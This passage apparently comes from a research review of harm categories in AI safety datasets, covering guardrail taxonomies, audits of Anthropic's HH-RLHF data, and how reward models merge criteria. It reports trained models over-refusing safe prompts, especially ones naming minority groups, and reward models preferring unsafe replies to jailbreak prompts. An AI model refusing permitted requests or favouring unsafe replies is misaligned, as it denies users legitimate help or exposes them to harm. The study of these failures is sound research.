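| Hate speech | 3 to 20 | 1 to 8 |
| Non-violent crime | 209 to 587 | 82 to 230 |

Berlin and Swanda attribute the contrast to the breadth of the categories. Non-violent crime can include piracy, drug production, fraud and hacking, and a short definition can't settle every case. For instance, AILuminate counts the illegal manufacture of firearms as a non-violent crime, but OpenAI's corresponding category excludes requests that involve procuring a weapon. HarmBench divides the same kinds of crime among separate labels for illegal activities, cybercrime, chemical and biological threats, and copyright. Anyone pooling HarmBench with another dataset has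 to decide which of these belong under "non-violent crime", and HarmBench has no written rules for the boundaries of its categories.

The close agreement on hate speech is weaker evidence than it looks. HarmBench has no hate speech category, so probably few of its conversations are hateful, and a question about film piracy isn't hate speech under any definition. The definitions differ on the distinction that GuardZoo's merge removed. AEGIS includes discrimination in its definition of hate, while AILuminate and Llama Guard 3 cover content that demeans or dehumanises people. The job advert would count as hate under AEGIS's definition but probably not under the other two. A test set with more cases like it could easily produce a much higher rate of disagreement.

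Annotators don't always follow detailed definitions. Four annotators labelled the conversations using the full rulebook, which lists piracy as a crime, yet three of them didn't flag a request to download a copyrighted film for free. There were about 100 similar cases. Groups of three annotators disagreed about non-violent crime in 301 of every 1,000 conversations, compared with 84 for three language models given the same rulebook. Annotators also tended to pick one category when several applied. Only two of the four labelled a request to insult a Jewish classmate with racial slurs as "harassment", probably because the others thought of it as hate speech. If annotators treat categories as alternatives, their labels will understate how much two harms overlap.

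Berlin and Swanda also criticise labels that cover a user's request and the model's reply together. If someone asks for a defamatory message about a colleague and the model refuses, the request is harmful but the reply isn't. A company that investigates repeat abusers needs to know about the request, while one that only wants to keep harmful text off its website doesn't. BeaverTails, one of GuardZoo's sources, gives each question-answer pair a single set of harm labels, so it can't serve both purposes without relabelling.

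### Twelve hazards reduced to seven

Cruz Filho and colleagues wanted a guardrail small enough to run on an ordinary computer processor. They built their categories from the twelve MLCommons hazards, merging some and extending others.

| New category | MLCommons hazards | Additions |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | Violent crimes; indiscriminate weapons | None |
| Hate and defamation | Hate; defamation | None |
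| Sexual content | Sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; sexual content | None |
| Self-harm | Suicide and self-harm | None |
| Sensitive information | Privacy; intellectual property | Leaks of confidential company information |
| Harmful advice | Specialized advice (such as medical, legal or financial) | Other harm that takes the form of advice |
| Illicit acts | Non-violent crimes | None |

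The researchers merged hazards when public data was too scarce, as with weapons and child sexual exploitation, or when they thought the same features of a text would reveal each hazard. For example, they grouped hate with defamation because both attack an identifiable target. But unlike hate, defamation depends on whether a claim about a real person is false, so a moderator who receives a "hate and defamation" alert can't tell from the label whether to check the facts.

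This problem is more serious in the sexual content category. A publisher of adult fiction may want to allow explicit scenes between adults but must never allow the sexual exploitation of children. The scheme assigns maximum severity to child abuse material but uses the same category code for all three hazards.

Cruz Filho and colleagues call the conversion "lossy but consistent". To compare results with the MLCommons benchmark, they expand each category back into all its hazards, so an alert about hate also counts as one about defamation. This rule gives the same answer every time, but it can't recover which hazard was present. The Reddit corpus paper treated predictions of "fairness" the same way.

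"Harmful advice", a category that Cruz Filho and colleagues extended, also did badly, with an F1 of about 0.20 across the full test data. Models usually misclassified it as safe text or illicit acts. The team blames the category's definition, since models of very different sizes failed on it, and proposes returning to the narrower MLCommons version. That may be right, but the smaller models had learned from Llama Guard 3's labels, so they would probably repeat its mistakes. "Illicit acts", which the team neither merged nor extended, also did badly on the test set that follows the MLCommons standard, with an F1 of 0.38 for Llama Guard 3. The team didn't train a guardrail on all twelve hazards for comparison or check its conversion of the test labels against human judgment.

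Their results suggest that developers could keep rare categories separate by giving errors on them more weight in training. Self-harm had only about 1,300 training examples, the fewest of the seven categories, but DistilBERT, a compact relative of BERT, scored 0.67 on it with this weighting and only 0.48 on hate and defamation. When the team removed the weighting from another small model's training, its score for self-harm fell from 0.57 to 0.20. Self-harm may be unusually easy to recognise from its vocabulary, so weighting might help less with weapons or defamation, but a developer can try it before giving up a category. Developers can also write more examples. Abdelnasser and colleagues found too few prompts about defamation and added 100 with the help of GPT-5.6.

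### How people inherit categories from the data they reuse

People who reuse a dataset tend to keep its categories. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that the practitioners they interviewed often adopted a source's definitions of harm and rarely challenged them. Two practitioners sampled harmful requests from AdvBench, and another built on the 14 categories in BeaverTails. One judged a dataset to be representative because it covered every category in a published taxonomy of risks. That check can't reveal a harm that the taxonomy omits or has merged with another.

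Datasets can also take on the definitions of harm built into the software used to filter or label them. One participant filtered conversations with OpenAI's moderation service and then with Llama Guard, so what counted as harmful depended partly on both tools' definitions. The same thing happens when one guardrail labels training data for another. Cruz Filho and colleagues corrected 1,711 labels after noticing that Llama Guard 3 often missed personal information, but they couldn't correct errors caused by weaknesses they hadn't found.

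Some participants used their own judgment in selecting prompts. One removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because the labels didn't match his understanding of copyright violation. Another chose mostly requests about illegal activity and fewer about fake celebrity news, which he considered less severe. These choices change what a category contains but not its name, so two studies that report results for "copyright" on HarmBench may have used different prompts.

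The interviews are good evidence of how inheritance happens but not of how common it is, because the sample was small and most participants worked in academia. Still, inheritance doesn't require a careless decision. Berlin and Swanda point out that Promptfoo and Garak, two open-source tools for testing AI systems, include HarmBench material, so their users can adopt its category boundaries without choosing a taxonomy.

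### The case for a shared standard

Results are hard to compare when each team defines its own harm categories. Cruz Filho and colleagues couldn't compare their guardrails with two well-known alternatives, ShieldGemma and Granite Guardian, because the categories didn't correspond closely enough. They argue that a public standard makes results comparable and gives other researchers a definition to cite. A shared standard also lets builders pool small datasets until each category has enough examples to train on. Ghosh and colleagues add that a standard developed by many organisations can draw on more resources than a single academic team has and can keep improving.

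These advantages matter, particularly to buyers who need to compare products. AILuminate reports a grade for each hazard and an overall grade, so users can see some differences that a single safety score would hide. A stable list also saves new teams from having to argue again over where to draw the line between fraud and hacking.

But datasets that share category names may still label the same conversation differently. AILuminate and Llama Guard 3 define non-violent crime in similar terms, yet any two definitions in Berlin and Swanda's comparison produced different labels for at least a fifth of the conversations. The AILuminate standard is also limited because its first version treats all regions alike. Ghosh and colleagues discuss bias only as a possible additional hazard, so the discriminatory job advert has no obvious place in the standard.

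Teams also change the MLCommons standard when they adopt it. Abdelnasser and colleagues dropped specialized advice because a disclaimer can make such advice acceptable, and automated guardrails can't judge disclaimers reliably. Cruz Filho and colleagues kept that category but broadened it. Both teams describe their categories as aligned with MLCommons, but their overall scores cover different harms. A team that adopts the standard can still keep each item's original label beside the new one, as Onuoha and colleagues did with their own mapping.

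## One "harmless" label for many kinds of harm

Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, published in 2022, uses one "harmless" label for conversations involving racism, theft, privacy violations and silly questions. The people who judged its responses decided for themselves what counted as harm, and nobody recorded their reasons. Developers who merge harm categories can usually go back to the source labels, but this dataset has no labels for separate kinds of harm.

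### How Anthropic collected the data

Crowdworkers chatted with an AI model and picked one of two candidate replies at each turn. They worked under two sets of instructions, and Anthropic kept the results from each set separate.

| | Helpful part | Harmless part |
|---|---|---|
| What workers wrote | Requests for advice, information or help with a task | Messages meant to provoke a harmful reply |
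| Which reply they picked | The more helpful and honest one | The more harmful one |
| Guidance | Basic instructions and a page of worked examples | Basic instructions to make the model say offensive or harmful things |
| Comparisons in the first round | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Comparisons in later rounds | 74,000 | 2,000 |

The guidance for the helpful part covered details such as invented websites and made-up statistics, but for the harmless part workers used their own idea of harm. Anthropic later suggested that some experienced workers treat factual errors about important matters as harmful. "More harmful" could therefore mean more racist, more useful to a burglar or less accurate.

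*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says Anthropic left harm undefined because it wanted to test a training method, not to prescribe what "harmless" means. The company also hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful as a smaller dataset with stricter checks. The paper adds that researchers alone shouldn't decide how AI models ought to behave, and suggests that an independent organisation could build a better dataset.

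These are sensible reasons for an experiment. An open instruction can also catch harms that a fixed list omits, such as discrimination, which is missing from AILuminate's hazards. But the instruction made each worker's idea of harm hidden context. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers' choices only about 63% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. That figure comes from a sample of the whole dataset, so different ideas of harm can explain only part of the disagreement.

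Workers also recorded how strongly they preferred one reply over the other. Anthropic dropped the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight, which removed another clue to how bad a reply was.

Defining several kinds of harm doesn't preserve the distinctions between them if the answer is still a single label. In *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), the instructions for an AI judge describe harmful replies as those that are offensive or discriminatory, help with dangerous or illegal acts, or give sensitive advice carelessly. The judge then answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether a reply is harmful, so a "yes" doesn't show which kind of harm it found.

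### What the audit found

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited the dataset in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, after developers had used it to train more than 200 models. They first used a program to group the red-team prompts by similarity. Three of the ten groups concerned crime (drugs, theft and other illegal acts) and two concerned language (racist and otherwise offensive). The other five were violence, privacy, sexual content, harmful pranks and "irrelevant". The researchers had to choose the number of groups themselves, so ten is not a count of the kinds of harm in the data.

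The prompts varied widely in severity. Some workers asked how to drug or rape someone, while others asked what noises dinosaurs made or what the model would write in alphabet soup. The dataset has no severity labels, so comparisons count equally in training however serious the prompt.

Chehbouni and colleagues then read a random tenth, about 4,200, of the conversations that workers had chosen as the more harmless of a pair.

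| Preferred reply | Share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable: the model refuses for safety reasons or explains why the request is harmful | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful: the reply is harmless only because the model failed, for example by talking nonsense or misunderstanding | 44.5% |
| Harmful, but less so than the alternative | 43.7% |

In one conversation, a user who claims to be a detective wants to frame a homeless man for murder. The "harmless" reply asks whether the user has any homeless friends to frame instead. The rejected reply suggests also accusing the man of an earlier killing. Knowing only that a reply was labelled "harmless" leaves 1.4 bits of uncertainty (entropy) about which of the three types it belongs to, close to the maximum of 1.6.

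The share of each type is more reliable than the individual labels. The researchers labelled the conversations themselves and read most of them only once. When they labelled 400 a second time, about 70% got the same label, an agreement score of 0.50 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the totals for each type barely changed. In one disagreement, one reader found a reply expressing the wish that the Black Lives Matter movement were less confrontational harmful, and another found it acceptable. The scheme also has no obvious category for a correct answer to an innocent question, such as the one about dinosaurs, so 11.8% may understate the share of good replies.

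### What models learned from the data

The audit also included a training experiment with three language models: GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B. Chehbouni and colleagues chose old models because newer ones might already have had safety training. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on chosen and rejected replies without a separate reward model. Each model learned from three versions of the data:

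- The helpful version had 118,263 comparisons from the helpful part alone.
- The full version had 160,800 comparisons from both parts.
- The filtered version had 154,076 comparisons, after the removal of every prompt that contained one of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young".

The main test was XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that may sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones. Each cell below gives the share of safe prompts refused, then the share of unsafe prompts refused.

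| Model | Helpful version | Full version | Filtered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0% / 0% | 34% / 61% | 23% / 49% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0% / 1% | 16% / 44% | 17% / 39% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0% / 1% | 26% / 63% | 21% / 59% |

Training with the broad label clearly made the models somewhat more cautious. In a separate test, it made all three models less likely to produce toxic text. But the models refused many safe requests. When asked how to terminate a contract, Pythia replied that it didn't understand the question. The test counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so it couldn't distinguish a deliberate refusal from a failure to understand. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's replies after training on the full version, compared with 0.1% after training on the helpful version.

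A second test inserted each of the 50 identity terms into the same 25 safe and 25 unsafe prompts. After training on the full version, GPT-2 refused very different shares of the safe prompts depending on the identity term.

| Group named in the prompt | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|
| African American | 92% |
| Hispanic | 88% |
| Young | 30% |
| Older | 20% |

The likely cause is that some groups appear mostly in hostile prompts. "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the harmless part of the data, while "old" and "young" are more common in the helpful part. A model can therefore learn to treat a group's name as a sign of danger. Filtering out the identity terms reduced refusals of safe prompts for almost every group. However, GPT-2 also refused fewer unsafe prompts after filtering, so part of the improvement may come from the model becoming less cautious overall. These refusal rates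 are weak evidence about current models, which are far larger and have had much more safety training.

### Which problems come from the broad label

The broad label doesn't record the kind or severity of harm, so a developer can't give privacy more weight than pranks, leave out the soup questions or check whether workers disagreed more about drugs than about racism. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that different harms need different remedies. Refusing every request that contains the word "killing" is annoying, but refusing requests that name a minority can add to existing inequality.

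The 43.7% of preferred replies that were harmful have another cause. Workers had to choose between two replies even when both were bad. More detailed categories don't prevent this. Annotators of BeaverTails, one of the sources of GuardZoo, checked each answer against 14 kinds of harm, yet 45% of the preferred answers in that dataset were still harmful. A developer can use those labels to find and remove the harmful answers, but would have to reread the conversations to do the same with Anthropic's data. The problem is easy to overlook because later descriptions make the label sound absolute or positive. The *Anthropic HH-RLHF* page on AIKosh, an Indian government data portal, was updated in August 2026 and describes replies as labelled by which is "more harmless", although workers had picked the more harmful one.

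Failed replies won because workers judged harm without considering quality. A garbled answer seldom hurts anyone, so it would also have won a comparison about privacy alone. Good replies are also scarce because workers continued each conversation from the more harmful reply, so later turns rarely show a model handling a bad request well. Anthropic recommended that others let workers pick the better reply instead.

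Finer labels wouldn't have changed how often workers mentioned particular groups either. But they could have shown a developer that most prompts naming a group were in a "racist language" category, and that the data needed more ordinary questions about that group. The training experiment doesn't isolate the harm done by the broad label, because none of the three versions had separate labels for different harms. A direct test would add such labels to the same comparisons and train one model with them and one without.

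Users of the data have often overlooked these distinctions. Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 prominent papers that cite Anthropic's work and found that fewer than half were about safety. Half mentioned a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, often as an unavoidable consequence of safety. Some conflict is real, and training one reward model on both parts of the data exposes it, but refusing a safe question because it mentions a minority does not make a model safer.

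### An audit of the values in preference data

In another early audit, *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) looked for values instead of harms. They drew seven broad values from philosophy and ethics journals and labelled 6,501 items from Anthropic's dataset by hand. Information seeking, meaning the pursuit of facts for immediate use, accounted for 37%, and wisdom or knowledge for 31%. Justice and human or animal rights came last, at 3%.

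They then trained a classifier that was about 80% accurate and applied it to the whole dataset and two others. The other two were WebGPT Comparisons, which contains answers to factual questions, and Alpaca GPT-4, which contains instructions with responses written by GPT-4.

| Value | Anthropic, chosen | Anthropic, rejected | WebGPT | Alpaca GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom or knowledge | 33.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% | 66.6% |
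| Information seeking | 31.7% | 31.8% | 5.7% | 26.5% |
| Justice and rights | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0.04% | 0.2% |

Obi and colleagues plausibly worry that models trained on so few examples about justice will handle such questions poorly. But the figures mostly describe what people talked about. The chosen and rejected columns are almost identical, so they don't show which values the workers preferred. The two texts in a pair are the same until the last reply, and the classifier processed at most 128 tokens (words or parts of words) of each. The conversation before the last reply averages about 155 tokens by Chehbouni and colleagues' count, so in many pairs the classifier probably never processed the words that differed.

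The labels also don't distinguish replies that respect a value from replies that violate it. One user asked how to make society less beneficial to women, and the preferred reply complied. Obi and colleagues give this as an example of "civility and tolerance", though they note that the reply is unethical. Their categories are also broad. "Justice and rights" covers fairness, privacy, personal freedom and the treatment of animals, so the audit can't show whether the data lacks examples of all four or only some.

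### Training with separate rules for different harms

For *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic used human feedback only on helpfulness and had an AI model supply the feedback on harm. More recently, OpenAI has written separate rules for each category of harm. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company used this approach for GPT-5.

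Every safety-related prompt has a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and the category's rules state which replies are unsafe. For instance, a question about how car thieves work may receive a broad overview but no usable instructions. During training, each reply gets a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1. Its reward is

r = h × s

A response with a severe violation has a safety score of s = 0 and gets no reward, however helpful it is. One with a minor violation keeps part of its reward. Suppose a detailed answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, while a general answer scores 0.6 and 1. Multiplying the scores gives rewards of 0.18 and 0.6, so training favours the general answer. A refusal can also score well if it gives a reason and offers a safe alternative, whereas a reply that shows no understanding of the request would score poorly.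 This addresses two faults of the 2022 data, which didn't record the severity of violations and allowed failed replies to score well.

Yuan and colleagues compared two otherwise similar models, one trained to refuse unsafe requests and one trained with the new reward. They also compared GPT-5 with o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to refuse. The test used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, which the researchers divided into benign, malicious and "dual-use", meaning their purpose was unclear.

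| Category | Share of prompts | Safety change in the controlled comparison | Safety change from o3 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit | 67% | Better on dual-use prompts, slightly worse on malicious ones | Better, especially on dual-use and malicious prompts |
| Hate | 14% | Better, especially on malicious prompts | Better, especially on malicious prompts |
| Sensitive information | 10% | Similar or better | Better |
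| Erotic | 9% | Similar or better | Better, especially on malicious prompts |

Safe replies also became more helpful in every category. In the controlled comparison, the two models were about equally safe on malicious prompts overall, but the new method did better on hate and slightly worse on illicit requests. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures on illicit requests were probably minor, because unsafe replies from the new method tended to be less severe. In a separate test on biological risks, 15% of GPT-5's unsafe replies posed moderate or high harm, compared with 43% of o3's.

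AI graders produced these results. They applied OpenAI's own rules when judging whether a reply was safe, but not when judging how severe the harm was. Human reviewers who hadn't seen the rules also preferred the new method, but they judged only illicit requests, not the other three categories. The experiment also doesn't show that separate categories caused the gains, because OpenAI had already used category rules to train o3, and the main change was in how training rewarded replies.

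The four categories in the results are still broad. "Illicit" ranges from shoplifting to biological weapons, and "sensitive information" combines leaks of personal data with defamation and political manipulation. A company couldn't use these scores to find out whether its model had become better at protecting home addresses.

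## What a reward model learns when criteria are merged

Two annotators can prefer different answers to the same question because they apply different criteria. If a dataset records only which answer won, a reward model trained on it must give each answer a single score. That score depends on how often annotators used each criterion and on which other answers the dataset contains. The top-scoring answer may not be the best at satisfying both criteria.

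### What the Bradley-Terry model assumes

The Bradley-Terry model predicts that people prefer A to B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), which depends on the gap between the two options' scores. If people disagree about a pair, the model treats the disagreement as random variation around scores that everyone shares. The model also predicts that odds multiply, which anyone can check. If people prefer A to C by odds of 3 to 2, and C to B by 3 to 2, they should prefer A to B by 9 to 4, or 69% of the time.

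Real comparisons needn't follow this pattern. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) examines which comparison data a Bradley-Terry model can represent. Often the model can't represent data with a hidden criterion. Two groups of annotators can each be perfectly consistent but disagree with each other, and then no single list of scores describes both groups' choices.

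### Why the scores follow Borda count

Developers fit the model anyway, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what the resulting scores mean. Let p(a,b) be the share of comparisons in which response a beats response b, across all the hidden criteria. With n responses, the Borda count of a is

BC(a) = (1/n) Σ_b p(a,b)

The sum includes a itself, which counts as a tie and adds 0.5. The Borda count is therefore the average probability that people prefer a to a response picked at random. It is named after an 18th-century voting rule in which each voter ranks the candidates and gives each one a point for every rival ranked below it. By the theorem, a reward model scores a above b exactly when BC(a) is greater than BC(b).

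The proof is short. Training adjusts each score until no small change would reduce the penalty, which happens when

Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b p(a,b)

The left side adds up, over all rivals, the share of comparisons the model predicts a will win, and the right side adds up the share a actually won. After training, the two totals are equal for every response. Since all responses are compared with the same set, a higher score always means a higher predicted total, so the response with the higher actual total must have the higher score.

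The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between pairs picked uniformly at random, and a model that can give each response any score independently of the others. The result still holds if training adds a small penalty for large scores. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, show that it also extends to cases where some responses appear more often than others, with those responses counting for more in the average. They trace the key equation to Zermelo, whose work came before Bradley and Terry found it independently. Real reward models have limited data and use one network to score everything, so the theorem describes them only approximately. In a simple simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the learned scores closely followed the Borda count.

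### Three ways to divide the painters' pay

In the earlier example, two painters earned $900, with one working 20 hours and the other 10. A user asks a model how they should divide the money, and the dataset contains three responses.

| Response | Division | Value by equality | Value by desert |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $450 and $450 | 1 | 0 |
| B | $600 and $300 | 0 | 1 |
| C | $525 and $375 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

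Suppose annotators judge by equality in 60% of comparisons and by desert in 40%. They rank the responses A, C, B when judging by equality and B, C, A when judging by desert. Response A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its Borda count is (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3 = 0.57. C beats B 60% of the time and A 40% of the time, so its count is 0.50. B's count is 0.43, so the reward model ranks A first.

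But C has the highest average value, at 0.90 compared with 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B. Each group would lose only a tenth of the value of its favourite by accepting the compromise. The comparisons don't record how small this loss is, because an annotator who slightly prefers A to C and one who strongly prefers it both choose A.

If the proportions are reversed, B wins with 0.57. If they are equal, all three responses tie. C always has 0.50, so no mixture of the two criteria puts it ahead of both alternatives. The dataset's proportions determined whether equality or desert prevailed, although the developer never chose between them. Sources can easily differ this much, as the forums in the Reddit corpus did.

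The fitted scores in the first case are about 0.27 for A, 0 for C and −0.27 for B. With these scores, the model predicts that A beats C 57% of the time and beats B 63% of the time. The true figure is 60% for each, so both predictions are wrong, but their average is correct, which follows from the proof.

The next stage of training can turn this modest lead into near-certainty. In the standard method, as Halpern and colleagues set it out, the best possible outcome of training gives each response a probability proportional to

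(original probability) × e^(β × score)

where β sets how strongly training pursues high scores. If the language model starts out equally likely to give each answer and β is 10, it ends up recommending the equal division 93% of the time. Annotators had preferred that division in only 60% of comparisons.

### How other responses in the dataset change the result

The Borda count also depends on which other responses are in the dataset. Suppose the dataset gains a clumsily worded version of C that everyone likes slightly less than C. C always beats this new response, while A beats it only when the annotator judges by equality. Adding clumsy versions of B helps B in the same way. In every row below, annotators judge by equality 60% of the time.

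| Responses in the dataset | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.50 | A |
| The same, plus one worse version of C | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.63 | C |
| The same, plus two worse versions of B | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.54 | B |

No one's opinion of the original three responses has changed. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models naturally produce many versions of the same answer, so the number of near-copies may reflect how a team generated its responses more than what people want. They describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many similar neighbors, but someone has to decide which responses count as similar. Pooling makes the problem harder to notice because each source generates responses in its own way. Pooling can therefore change a response's rank even when the sources use their criteria in identical proportions.

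Annotators who understand the rule can also exploit it. In the original case, those who judge by desert end up with A, which they consider worthless. If they claimed to prefer C to B, C's Borda count would rise to 0.63, enough to beat A. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences.

### Why comparisons can't identify the best compromise

Suppose both groups value C at 0.1 instead of 0.9. The responses still rank A, C, B by equality and B, C, A by desert. All the comparisons and scores stay the same, but C now has the lowest average value of the three. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, when the criterion is hidden, no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, no matter how many comparisons it has.

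In one special case, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value. This happens when the hidden context adds random variation to each response's value independently, and the variation follows the same reasonably ordinary distribution for every response. These conditions may fairly describe tired or careless annotators, but they don't fit a choice between equality and desert, which raises the value of one response while lowering that of another.

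Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a form of US aid for students from low-income families. A few users need the information to work out whether they can afford college. A chatbot trained with a reward model based on everyone's comparisons would learn to mention the grant less. However, if the rule gave more weight to strong preferences, a small group with extreme preferences could decide the outcome.

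Recording the criterion doesn't fully solve this problem. If annotators always choose the response they value more, the equality comparisons are the same whether C is worth 0.9 or 0.1. But the labels would show that two groups rank the responses in opposite orders, so a developer would know to ask how acceptable each group finds the compromise. Halpern and colleagues review other sources of information, such as several comparisons from each annotator or the time an annotator takes to choose. Under some conditions, these reveal more about the population than single choices do.

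### One reward model for helpfulness and harmlessness

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their ideas on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, in which workers judged one part by helpfulness and the other by harm. It was often clear from the prompt which criterion applied, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the original criterion, it agreed with the human label 63% of the time, about as often as Anthropic's own researchers did.

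They then trained three reward models from Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta: one on only helpfulness labels, one on only harmlessness labels, and one on both without marking which was which. The main test used 187 pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, which are messages designed to get around a model's safety training. One reply in each pair was safe and the other was unsafe. A second test measured how often each reward model's preference matched people's judgments of which of two replies to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

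| Reward model | Preferred the unsafe reply | Agreed with people on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, mean and variance | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, scored cautiously | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both, ten possible scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, scored cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

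The combined single-score model preferred the unsafe reply in a quarter of the pairs. Unsafe replies often do what the user asked, so they do well on helpfulness, and the single score can't show that they fail on harmlessness. The model trained on harmlessness alone rarely made this mistake, but it judged helpfulness no better than chance.

Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that hiding the criterion behind each label is one cause of successful jailbreaks. Their results fit that conclusion, but they did not train a reward model on both kinds of label with the criterion marked, so the experiment can't show how many of the 47 errors recording the criterion would have prevented. They also tested only the reward models and did not train a chatbot with them. They note that a developer who knows which criterion each label reflects could train separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness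 and combine them by an explicit rule.

### Predicting a range of scores

The last four rows of the table come from distributional preference learning, the method that gives the paper its title. It predicts a range of possible scores for each response, to represent how the response's value varies with the hidden context. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and replaces the Bradley-Terry formula with

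P(a over b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²))

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The other version assigns a probability to each of ten evenly spaced scores. In both, a wide range is supposed to indicate that the criteria disagree, not that the model has seen too little data.

The reward models that predicted a range were safer only when the researchers scored each reply by the bottom end of its range, the value its score had only a 1% chance of falling below. For the first version, this cautious score is about μ − 2.33s, where μ is the mean and s is the standard deviation. When the researchers ranked replies by their average scores instead, both versions preferred the unsafe reply more often than the ordinary combined model did. Suppose an unsafe reply has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while a refusal has a mean of 0.5 and a standard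 deviation of 0.3. The unsafe reply ranks higher by mean, but the refusal ranks higher by cautious score, at −0.20 compared with −1.33.

With this rule, the better version ranked the unsafe reply higher in 25 of the 187 pairs, down from 47 for the ordinary combined model. Its accuracy on helpfulness was two percentage points lower than the ordinary model's.

Developers can also use the method to look for signs of a hidden criterion in a dataset. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses rather than from the range of scores for each response. For the first version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the two combined. The figure doesn't identify the criteria, so someone still has to read the disputed responses. The cautious rule has a similar limitation, because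 it marks down any response that divides annotators. That is useful when the dispute is about safety, but it could also push a model away from good answers on controversial subjects.

### Telling the reward model which objective applies

An objective-conditioned reward model receives the criterion as an input, along with the prompt and the response, so it can give the same response a high score for helpfulness and a low one for harmlessness. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) studies when such a model can apply a criterion to prompts that annotators judged only by the other criterion.

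They used the relabelled Anthropic data, in which some ordinary requests were judged by harmlessness and some provocative ones by helpfulness. They call a comparison consistent if the criterion matches the type of prompt, as it always did in the original data. They built six training sets of 30,000 comparisons, each with equal numbers of helpfulness and harmlessness judgments, and varied the consistent share from 50% to 100%.

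All three of their reward models received the objective label and worked from the internal representations of Llama 3 8B:

- The basic model took the label as one more input.
- The two-headed model computed a shared representation of the text, then used a separate scoring component for each objective.
- The adversarial model was a two-headed model whose training also discouraged the shared representation from revealing the objective.

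The table shows how often each model predicted the preferred response in inconsistent comparisons that it had not seen before. Guessing gives 50%.

| Consistent share of training data | Basic | Two-headed | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

When every training comparison was consistent, all three models did only slightly better than chance on inconsistent ones, even though they had the label. They scored between 64% and 68% on consistent comparisons, so an ordinary test would not have exposed the weakness. The label and the type of prompt had always changed together in training, so the models had no examples of how a helpfulness judge responds to a provocative prompt.

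This is a serious limitation for pooled data, where each source usually has its own prompts and its own criterion. A column naming the criterion preserves that information but doesn't supply the missing combinations of prompt and criterion. A developer would need those combinations to judge, for instance, how helpful a reply is to a safe question that sounds dangerous, such as one about terminating a contract. Making just 10% of the comparisons inconsistent (3,000 of 30,000) raised the adversarial model's accuracy from 53.5% to 58.9%.

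The adversarial model uses the technique that Guo and colleagues used to hide a text's source from a moral classifier. Their training risked erasing a distinction that no label recorded. Here each objective has its own scoring component, so the model can keep the two criteria separate even if the shared representation doesn't encode which one applies.

Because every model in the study received the objective label, the results don't show how much the label itself helped. GPT-3.5 also supplied the inconsistent labels, so part of the gap between consistent and inconsistent scores may come from the change of judge. Comparisons within the table avoid that problem.

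Other projects write each criterion out in words, which allows for more than two. For *Omni-Reward* (2025), annotators wrote several criteria for each prompt and then chose between responses on each one. The finished benchmark has 3,725 preferences. The team discarded 23% of the original items because the criteria were invalid, then another 15% because the annotators' preferences conflicted, so people can disagree about how a criterion applies even when they know which one to use.

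### When the criteria agree

Merging does little damage when the criteria favour the same response, as equality and desert do when both painters work the same hours. Separating the data in such cases can even be harmful, because it leaves each part of the model with fewer examples to learn from.

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin et al., 2025) makes this argument mathematically for differences between people. If everyone has the same preferences, a reward model that distinguishes between people can't predict any better than one that doesn't, and may need more examples to do as well. If people disagree, that model can achieve a lower error. In a simulation, each rater liked or disliked 13 features of a text, such as its length. As the raters' tastes became more varied, the ordinary reward model did worse, while the performance of a model that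 learned each rater's tastes hardly changed, provided it had enough internal features to represent them.

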